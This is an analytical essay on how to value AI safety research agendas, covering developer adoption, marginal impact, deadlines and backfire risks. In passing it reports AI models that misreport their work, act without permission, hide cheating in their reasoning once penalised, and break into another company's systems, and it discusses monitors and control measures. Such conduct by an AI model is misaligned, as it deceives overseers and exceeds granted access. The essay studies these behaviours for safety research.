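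The mixed scenario accounts for less than a quarter of the risk but more than half of the research's value, because the danger in it is serious and there is a fair chance that someone will act on the result. A similar pattern may explain why Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

An agenda can also be designed for careless developers. Suppose that two techniques are certain to work. One removes 60% of the risk but is expensive, so its adoption probabilities in the three scenarios are 90%, 30% and 0%. The other removes only 25% but costs very little, and its adoption probabilities are 100%, 80% and 40%. Their expected reductions are

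expensive: (0.9% + 2.4% + 0%) × 60% = 2.0%

cheap: (1% + 6.4% + 10%) × 25% = 4.4%

The cheaper technique is worth more than twice as much as the better one, and most of its value comes from developers who would never have paid for the better one.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers' recent conduct gives some evidence about which scenario is closest to the truth. Google does not penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning, the notes they make before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why by describing a training run in which a penalty for cheating on tasks was accidentally applied to the reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became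 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before.

Google, a major developer, follows a recommendation from safety research and has its own data to justify it. But the rule requires little sacrifice, and developers have commercial reasons to want to know when their models cheat, so Google's example is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a technique that made its models noticeably worse. The example also shows that a company can break its own rule by accident. The run in which this happened was small and contributed to no product, but the same mistake in a larger run could cancel the benefit of a policy the company had sincerely adopted.

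OpenAI made a more expensive choice in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at most a few weeks before its planned launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. In alignment tests, however, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission.

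This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI even when the model is more capable than the last one, but weaker evidence that tests for subtler dangers can. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or uses tools they never approved, so the company had business reasons to hold the model back. It would have less business reason to hold back a model that pleased every customer but failed a test for hidden goals. The cancelled release also doesn't show how the company uses a model internally, where much of the danger from scheming may lie. However, OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it.

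The example with three scenarios shows how far such news should move an estimate. If a cancellation like this had a 60% chance of happening in the cautious scenario, 40% in the mixed one and 20% in the careless one, Bayes' rule would change the scenarios' probabilities from 10%, 40% and 50% to about 19%, 50% and 31%. The risk-weighted adoption probability would rise from 22% to 30%, but the average baseline risk would fall from 34% to 27.5%. The product of risk and adoption would therefore rise only from 7.4% to about 8.3%, because good news about developers makes them more likely to adopt the agenda's result but also leaves less risk for it to remove.

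Other events suggest that developers' willingness to slow down for safety can change within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes delays costly. In September the heads of both joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, so its position in August doesn't prove that it was unwilling to adopt safety research. But whether "the leader" would have accepted a delay that month depended on which of the two companies was meant.

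Outside evaluators could make adoption easier to check. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR has six people at the company, which cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

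These evaluators may be able to see whether a company applies a technique it claims to use, but they can't make it apply one. What they learn may also not reach outsiders who are trying to estimate adoption. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

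Public commitments are also evidence, though incomplete. Cheng points out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of the company's highest-priority goals, has no goal for alignment. The company may have one that isn't listed, but outsiders can't use the roadmap to hold the company to it.

### How long it takes to go from paper to use

Even a developer that eventually adopts a technique may do so too late. Monitoring models' reasoning is one example of how long adoption can take. In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) showed that one AI model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This could work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs, and the monitor could be the weaker model. By September 2026, OpenAI was applying universal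 monitoring of both reasoning and actions.

The delay was therefore at most about 18 months, and it may have been much shorter, because the company could have started well before it described the practice. The researchers also worked at OpenAI, so they didn't have to persuade another organisation to try their idea. A technique from an independent institute may take longer. Delays can also be measured only for techniques that developers adopt, so averaging them would make adoption look faster and more certain than it is.

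Some outside research already involves people who work at the companies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler, Braun et al., 2026) presents a way to measure which training pressures make a misaligned trait more common. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, but one member works at OpenAI and another at Anthropic. These two could explain the method to colleagues who train models, which should make the companies more likely to try it, although their involvement doesn't commit either company to using it.

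An 18-month delay would fit within the upper part of Plan B's range of one to three years, but it is longer than the roadmap's maximum lead of 12 months under Plan C. If the leading company waited until it was in danger to adopt a technique, it would have to do so in much less than 18 months.

Companies can adopt safety measures after a shock. When OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI did not find out for a week. It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. The changes included more monitoring of its agents and better isolation of its test environments, both of which engineers already knew how to do. If an agenda has produced only a promising paper when such a shock comes, it would still need months of development before a company could use it.

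## What extra work adds, and whether it comes in time

The formula uses the change in success probability that the extra work causes. Estimators often get this wrong by dividing an agenda's total effect by the number of people who work on it. That gives the average impact, but someone choosing a career or a grant needs the marginal impact, the effect of one more unit of work. When each new worker adds less than the last, the average impact is always larger than the marginal impact. Estimators also often assume that the result would never exist without the extra work, when in many cases others would find it later.

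### 49 microdooms or 290

A simple model from 2023 shows how far apart the average and the marginal figure can be. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. This formula reproduces the model's result for n workers:

Risk reduction = 20% × ln(n + 1) ÷ ln(100,001)

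With 350 workers, the reduction in risk is about 10.2 percentage points, an average of about 290 microdooms per worker. The 351st worker adds 49 microdooms, about a sixth of that average.

Most of that gap comes from the earliest workers. On a logarithmic curve, the first 18 people account for half of everything the 350 achieve. The average spreads their contribution over all 350 people, but a newcomer can't repeat it. If a funder doubled the field to 700 people, the gain would average about 34 microdooms per new worker. That is less than the first new worker would add, because each additional worker contributes less than the one before.

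The estimate depends much more on the size of the present workforce than on the size of the ideal one. If 3,500 people already worked in the field, one more would avert only 5 microdooms, instead of the original 49. Raising the ideal workforce from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original figure only to 35.

One of the 2023 model's two variants assumes that the 350 workers already lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution, with a tenth of them producing 90% of the effect. The mean is then 286 microdooms per worker, but the median worker accounts for only 31, and even a worker at the 90th percentile accounts for 269, which is below the mean. These are average figures because they divide the field's current effect among its current workers. If the marginal figure were again a sixth of the average, a typical newcomer would add about 5 microdooms.

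The linear variant assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with each new person contributing equally. Each one then reduces risk by about 10 microdooms, so the marginal effect is the same as the average effect.

The model's maker concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, which is equivalent in expectation to saving 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. At $5,000 per life saved, roughly what the best global health charities need, that would be worth $40 million. NunoSempere's threshold is only $54,000 per microdoom because he based it on the community's budget rather than on the value of lives.

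### Dividing by headcount

In 2022, someone deciding whether to work on AI safety made a table of what such a career would be worth under different opinions about AI and the long-term future, from very sceptical to very worried. The career looked valuable under nearly all of them. The exception combined confidence that plenty of other people will do the work, that the work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

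One step in the calculation divided the chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. That chance was 10% in scenarios where AI was misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter. A commenter objected that this gave the average impact per researcher rather than the impact of adding more researchers. The commenter thought 500 people would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would, so the second 500 must add less than the first.

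The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, removes a fixed fraction of the risk. He expected a fraction of 5–10% to give results a little smaller than the table's. If the risk were 20% and past effort equaled 1,000 careers (both numbers are invented), one more career would avert 15 to 30 microdooms.

The table's maker accepted the point and added a correction for diminishing returns. The correction assumes that each new researcher contributes less than the last by a constant proportion, which is set by estimating how much of the effect half as many researchers would achieve. If they would achieve 70% of it, the marginal researcher contributes 38% as much as the average one. If they would achieve only half of it, returns don't diminish and no correction is needed.

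Another participant thought the exchange was nitpicking, because nobody can write down how talent turns into results. For example, a logarithmic curve can't describe a case where a researcher a hundred times better than anyone else has no chance of solving alignment alone, but an organisation built around that person might succeed.

The 2023 model shows how large this difficulty is. On its logarithmic curve, half of the 350 workers would achieve 88% of the effect. If the correction for the 2022 table uses the same 88%, the next worker adds 21 microdooms instead of 49. Two estimators can therefore agree on the field's present effect, and on what half the field would achieve, and still differ by more than a factor of two on how much the next person adds. But uncertainty about the curve doesn't justify going back to dividing by headcount, which also assumes a shape for the curve, a straight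 line.

The table's maker had a better answer to another worry, that a few exceptional people make most progress. Someone who doesn't yet know how good they will be should estimate their contribution from the mean for newcomers, not the median, because they have some chance of being exceptional. Once they have evidence about their own ability, the mean no longer applies.

### What a few months are worth

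Cotton-Barratt points out that if one person doesn't solve a research problem, the usual alternative is that somebody solves it later. For a malaria vaccine, the extra work is worth the benefit of having the vaccine during the interval. An alignment result has to exist by a deadline, the last moment at which developers can still apply it to the dangerous system. Finding it earlier helps only if the deadline falls in the interval:

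**Gain in success probability = chance that the deadline falls between the date with the extra work and the date without it**

In an invented case, a team brings a result forward by six months. The deadline has a 30% chance of arriving during the year in question, spread evenly over the months. The team's gain is

0.5 × 30% = 15%

With a baseline risk of 10%, a 50% chance of adoption and 30% effectiveness, those six months are worth 2,250 microdooms.

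The calculation assumes that the result is nearly ready and the deadline has not yet passed. If the team would finish in two years, and the deadline has a 30% chance of arriving each year, the result has only a 49% chance of arriving before the deadline. The gain then falls to about 7.4 percentage points, or 1,100 microdooms. For a result ten years away, the same six months are worth about 64 microdooms. As with the other factors, the 30% has to be the chance in worlds that are heading for the catastrophe, where the deadline may come sooner than in the average world.

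If nobody else would ever find the result, the team that finishes in two years gets credit for all 49 points instead of 7.4. The estimate therefore depends on who else is working on the problem and when they would find it. A grant application that describes only what the team will produce leaves this out.

Cotton-Barratt also gives a rule for small contributions. If a field will put in R units of effort in the year it finds the solution, one extra unit now brings the solution forward by 1/R years. Suppose 100 researchers will be working on the agenda in that year. An extra researcher-year today then brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. If the annual chance of the deadline is 30%, this adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success, which comes to 45 microdooms in the invented case.

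The rule assumes that effort is interchangeable and that other funders don't react. Adding staff may not speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the one before. An early grant may attract other funders, or lead them to decide that the agenda no longer needs help. If a second funder would have hired the same team six months later, the first funder's grant starts the work six months earlier and frees the second funder's money for something else. Cotton-Barratt includes such freed resources in his estimate, discounting them if their owners would use them less well, but he thinks they will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

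### Early or late AI

The value of extra work also depends on which deadline it is for. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared a case where AI with roughly human-level general abilities arrives within 20 years with one where it takes 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later case was much more likely. But in that case far more people would have time to work on the problem before AI arrived, so with diminishing returns an extra year of research would add less.

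He took the chance that a unit of work solves the problem to be proportional to n/r. Here r is all the research that people will have done by the deadline, and n is how relevant present work is compared with work done just before it. People can see more clearly what would help with AI that arrives soon, so n is usually higher for the early case. The value of work on the early case relative to the later one is

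v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total research by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
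| Research already done, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

This assumes that present work has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. A researcher who makes the total 1% larger today then leaves it 1% larger at every later date. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the extra years no longer dilute it. What matters is how small the field is now, because a small field is easier to enlarge by 1%. The ratio becomes

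v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

and work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded that work for the later case was useful mainly for attracting more people, and he leaned weakly towards more work on the early case. He also suspected that people neglected it because they dislike looking foolish. Someone who prepares for a 1% chance will nearly always seem, afterwards, to have wasted their time.

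The estimates behind the medians differ widely. For the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153. The second model's results range from 0.17 to 17. The extreme answers may have come from different people, so perhaps nobody believed either combination. Still, Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could change a definite preference for the early case into a definite one for the later case. Only the probabilities came from people who had discussed the question first.

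### The same model with forecasts from 2026

Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk gave a median of 2033 for the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely. Someone who agrees might assign a probability of 55% to the early case and 35% to the later one, a ratio of 1.6. With the other medians unchanged, the result is then 24 in the first model and 4.8 in the growth model, so the early case now comes out ahead in both.

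Some forecasts are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. With these numbers, a boundary in 2035 has little use, and an estimator might move it to the end of 2027. If all the remaining probability falls within the later period, p(S)/p(L) is between about 0.5 and 1.9.

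The other inputs have to change with it. Relevance now depends heavily on the project. A project that takes three years is irrelevant to a 2027 deadline, so all its value comes from the later case, however likely the early one is. A project that could change how companies test their models within three months might be worth far more in the early case. The growth model adds little before 2028, because recruiting and training people takes too long to produce results.

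The short forecasts also make it more valuable to finish nearly complete results sooner. If the probability were spread evenly from November 2026 to the end of 2027, the deadline would have a 15–28% chance of falling within any given six months of that period. The forecasters put more of the probability towards the end, so gaining six months would be worth less early in the period and more later.

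The ratio of total research, r(L)/r(S), is the hardest input to revise. If the later period starts in 2028, it adds only a few years of human work, which suggests a ratio well below 10. But AI may do a great deal of alignment research in those years, which would push the ratio far above 10.

### How much faster AI makes research

The best evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

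The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking how well the evidence supports the central estimate.

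Lifland and colleagues translate METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on an AI than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

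Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

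None of this measures alignment research, which could speed up by more or by less. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* thought that much safety work needs little computing power. If so, a tenfold increase in labour could speed it up by far more than a factor of two. But METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, and much alignment research depends on judgement. Suppose AI makes part of the work ten times faster and the rest no faster. Alignment research then keeps up with a doubling in the pace of AI progress only if the faster part makes up at least 56% of the work.

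Falling behind matters because the same acceleration brings the deadline closer. If, at the old pace, an agenda needs three more years and the deadline is three years away, the agenda still finishes exactly on time if both go twice as fast. If the research speeds up by only 30% while progress toward the deadline doubles, the agenda needs 2.3 years but has only 1.5.

There is some direct evidence that AI can do alignment research when the results are measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures and compares AI researchers with 28 people who had at least a year of technical safety experience. The AI researchers worked only on failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, which is the part of alignment research that is easiest to speed up. Nobody tested whether the improvements lasted after extensive further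 training on other tasks.

### Will later AI labour swamp the work people do now?

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes the goal as AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A developer with such AI could do all the work humans would have done, but much faster.

In one older calculation, a cautious developer pauses and puts its AI to work on alignment, where it can generate 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If a hundred tokens produce as much progress as one second of a human researcher's time, this equals the labour of 200,000 researchers working without a break.

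Companies may not devote that much to safety. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* considers a company that spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and the same share later. Five percent of the 200,000 researchers is 10,000, still almost thirty times the workforce in the 2023 microdoom model. By Cotton-Barratt's rule, if the agenda succeeds in a year with 10,000 researcher-years of effort, an extra researcher-year today brings the solution forward by 53 minutes. This reduces the 45 microdooms in the invented case to less than half a microdoom.

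This is a strong argument against doing now what AI will soon do cheaply, such as running many routine experiments, but a much weaker one against work that affects how well people use the AI. When returns are logarithmic, the gain depends on the proportional increase in labour, so making a large amount of later labour slightly more productive can be worth more than years of direct research. In the earlier invented problem, where AI was going to add 99,000 researcher-years to the 1,000 already spent, 20 researcher-years from a human team raised the chance of success by only 0.003 points. If the team's findings also made the AI labour 1% more productive, the gain would be about 0.15 points, fifty times as much.

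The main dispute is whether people now can have that kind of influence. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* suggests that how well the future goes may depend meaningfully on which research directions receive the AI labour. Directions differ, for example, in how well many workers can pursue them in parallel. Someone has to judge this before the labour arrives, or at least before a short critical period ends. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* reports that some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within 6 to 12 months. It argues that institutions limit automated alignment research more than the AI's abilities do, and institutions take time to build.

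*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case for steering. It describes an early stage of automation in which AI agents run experiments and improve scores on alignment tests, while people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Those decisions are hard because nobody can safely measure the most important thing, whether a very capable AI would do serious harm given the chance. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they prove.

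Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. And because copies of one AI share the same weights and training, the same error may recur across a thousand of their experiments. Earlier research on how to check such work, or how to train agents to do it reliably, would then make the agents' later work more valuable.

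AI better than the top human experts might also be better at choosing directions and catching errors, but it would soon make present guidance obsolete only if people could trust it before it took over the job. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that building the final automated alignment researcher is the last alignment work that humans do. If that system is misaligned, its speed doesn't help, and no amount of later labour makes up for the missing human work. Bowkis and colleagues' own outline of the plan likewise depends on the first generation of agents not scheming.

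Since neither view is certain, an estimator can calculate the team's contribution under each and weight the results by the probability of each view. The table does this for the invented example, using invented probabilities and the same baseline risk in each case.

| Case | Probability | Rise in success probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline comes before AI does much alignment research | 20% | 0.29 points | 0.057 points |
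| AI does most of the research, and the team doesn't affect how | 50% | 0.003 points | 0.001 points |
| AI does most of the research, and the team makes it 1% more productive | 30% | 0.15 points | 0.044 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.10 points** |

The most likely case adds almost nothing to the team's value. More than half of that value comes from the 20% chance that AI labour arrives too late, and nearly all the rest comes from the chance to steer that labour. The average is for a team that can help in both ways, so a project that could help in only one would need a separate estimate.

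## Research that adds risk

A team might publish a training method that does nothing to stop deceptive AI but helps companies build more powerful models sooner. The backfire term subtracts the risk that such research adds. Without it, the score would be a product of probabilities, which can't be negative, so even the worst possible agenda would score zero.

### What a week of acceleration costs

Suppose an agenda averts 300 microdooms but brings advanced AI forward by a week, and each month of delay is worth 1,000 microdooms (all invented numbers). The week costs

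1,000 × 7 ÷ 30.4 = 230 microdooms

and the net gain is 70. If the agenda brings advanced AI forward by ten days, the cost is about 330 microdooms and the agenda increases the risk by about 30. It breaks even at just over nine days.

Delay is valuable mainly because it gives safety research more time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development, other things being equal, lowers the chance of solving the core technical problems, and that fierce competition draws people and AI labour away from safety. If the value assigned to a month of delay already covers all safety research, also lowering this agenda's success probability for a lost week would count the same loss twice.

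The result depends heavily on how much a month of delay reduces risk. One sceptic about pausing AI said the case for a pause would be much stronger if five years of delay cut existential risk by something like 10 percentage points, which is about 1,700 microdooms a month. At that rate, speeding up AI by six days would be enough to make the agenda harmful. He doubted that delay would help so much, but others expect far more from a well-timed pause of five years or less.

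*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its main scenario, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Taking one month longer would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. The chance of survival is e^(−hazard), which is 25% at full speed, so the extra month raises it by roughly 25% × 0.083, or 2.1 percentage points (21,000 microdooms).

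The agenda would also do more good in such a dangerous world. If the estimate that it averts 300 microdooms assumed a 10% baseline risk, the figure would rise to 2,250 at a 75% baseline. A week of acceleration would still add about 4,800.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and even their sign can change. In his model, slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models already in use. If safety researchers learn little in the extra time, a month of delay adds risk, and an agenda that speeds up development should get credit for doing so.

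### Acceleration compared with added safety

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways alignment work can speed up AI development. A model that does what its developer wants is more useful, including for building the next model. Alignment research can also produce insights that make models more capable, and its successes can increase interest in building powerful AI.

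Guest and colleagues advise public funders to prefer work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness. A grant for work that a company would have done anyway averts little risk, and it may free the company's money for capability research.

A similar proposal is to score research by its "dual-useness ratio", which compares how much a technique brings advanced AI forward with how much it improves the chance of a good outcome. This avoids arguments about whether a technique is "really" alignment or capability research, since many are both. The proposal also includes a prediction of bias, in that people who join an AI company to work on alignment may look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one they can just about defend to their friends.

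The ratio shows whether an agenda helps, but not how much. In the invented example, each day of acceleration adds 33 microdooms, so an agenda must avert at least 33 per day of acceleration to avoid increasing risk. The first agenda averts 300 and causes seven days of acceleration, which is 43 averted per day. A second agenda that averts 60 and causes one day of acceleration has a better ratio, but its net reduction is only 27 microdooms, compared with about 70 for the first. If the two cost the same and a funder can support only one, the first is better.

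A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argued that fear of advancing capabilities has almost certainly done more to close off opportunities for alignment than to slow AI. Another commenter had the opposite impression but admitted that the question would be hard to study objectively.

Safety rules are also harder to design when safety research speeds up capabilities. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when capabilities arrive. A regulator can fix the share for safety in advance and lose little, even without knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. In that case, the loss depends on how large the side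 effect turns out to be.

### Christiano and human feedback

The best-known dispute about acceleration concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and in 2023 he defended his decision to do so.

He argued that researchers could hardly work on harder alignment problems before they had put basic solutions into practice. More ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same components. He gave no figure for the benefit. His estimate of the downside, which he called a wild guess, was that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

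A critic thought the harm was much greater. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and he attributed at least half of its impact to training with human feedback. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this figure unreasonable, because companies could have trained a similar chatbot on examples of good conversations, and the public would soon have discovered anyway how good language models had become.

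Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they had thought. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building human-level AI.

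Using the invented figure of 230 microdooms added per week, half of the critic's range adds 920 to 1,840 microdooms. Three days, one reading of Christiano's "few days", adds about 100. The estimates don't cover quite the same thing, since Christiano's was for his own work and the critic's was for a product that many people built.

Christiano also argued that somebody else would have developed the method once it became commercially important. If he is right, both the harm and the benefit of his work are smaller. The critic recalled that people working on human feedback used to say it might not happen without them. An estimator has to use the same assumption about what would have happened without the work when calculating its harm and its benefit.

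Christiano conceded a strong argument against the value of his early work, which is that most of the follow-up research did not work well until models were much larger. He had underestimated the model size that debate would need by a factor of about 100, so researchers could have worked on something else until then.

Later evidence partly supports the critic. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, apparently without training it on human feedback, and it behaved so aggressively that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Another participant blamed poor training, because other models without human feedback had done better. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, which is clearer evidence that bad behaviour can keep a capable model off the market, and therefore that a method for correcting it can bring releases forward.

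Christiano's defence also applied to a particular period. He thought that speeding up AI by a week did little harm in 2018 because so few people were working on AI risk. People now do far more safety work in a week, so someone who publishes a technique with the same side effect today can't rely on that argument.

### False assurance

A safety technique can also add risk by making people too confident. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer builds a model that would cause a catastrophe if released, but holds it back out of general caution. If a new test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing that model, and the developer trusts the result, the test adds 1% × 5%, or 500 microdooms. The test adds no risk if the developer would have released the model anyway. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

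People can respond to better safety by taking more risk, even if they understand the danger perfectly. *Notes on risk compensation* illustrates this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The essay models a company that chooses how capable an AI system to deploy. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work. The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The table sets k to 1.

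| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78% if the company changed nothing else. But the company also deploys a more capable system, and the chance falls to 47%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find that when no rival state is using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may achieve little or even backfire.

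The harm disappears if the company is already deploying the most capable system it can use. If C could never exceed 1, the last row would show 78%. A commenter replied that AI companies weren't holding back much, so there was little caution for safety work to undo. The essay's author largely agreed, but thought this could change. It has changed at least a little, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A quick fix for that model's faults would have let the release go ahead.

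Wei Dai applies similar reasoning to the choice of problems. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and governments can see them and will probably not allow deployment until someone solves them. Solving these problems allows earlier deployment, which leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders overlook. Work on legible problems may therefore have negative value. Making an overlooked problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

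Commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another distrusted any argument that opposes a straightforward improvement because people might respond badly to it. Wei Dai answered that researchers could defend capability work in the same way, since it also does harm only if people deploy the result too early or fail to secure it.

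### Failures that would have served as warnings

If small failures make companies and governments more careful, a technique that prevents them may leave everyone less prepared for a large one. One version of this argument, made after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures prompt more effort, which reduces failures, and effort then falls. Extra work that only removes warning signs may therefore have little lasting effect.

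By this argument, control measures may suppress useful warnings while AI is too weak to take over, but they become essential once AI could take over if they weren't in place. The author therefore suggests that companies might delay using control techniques, though he isn't sure how long companies would need to implement them.

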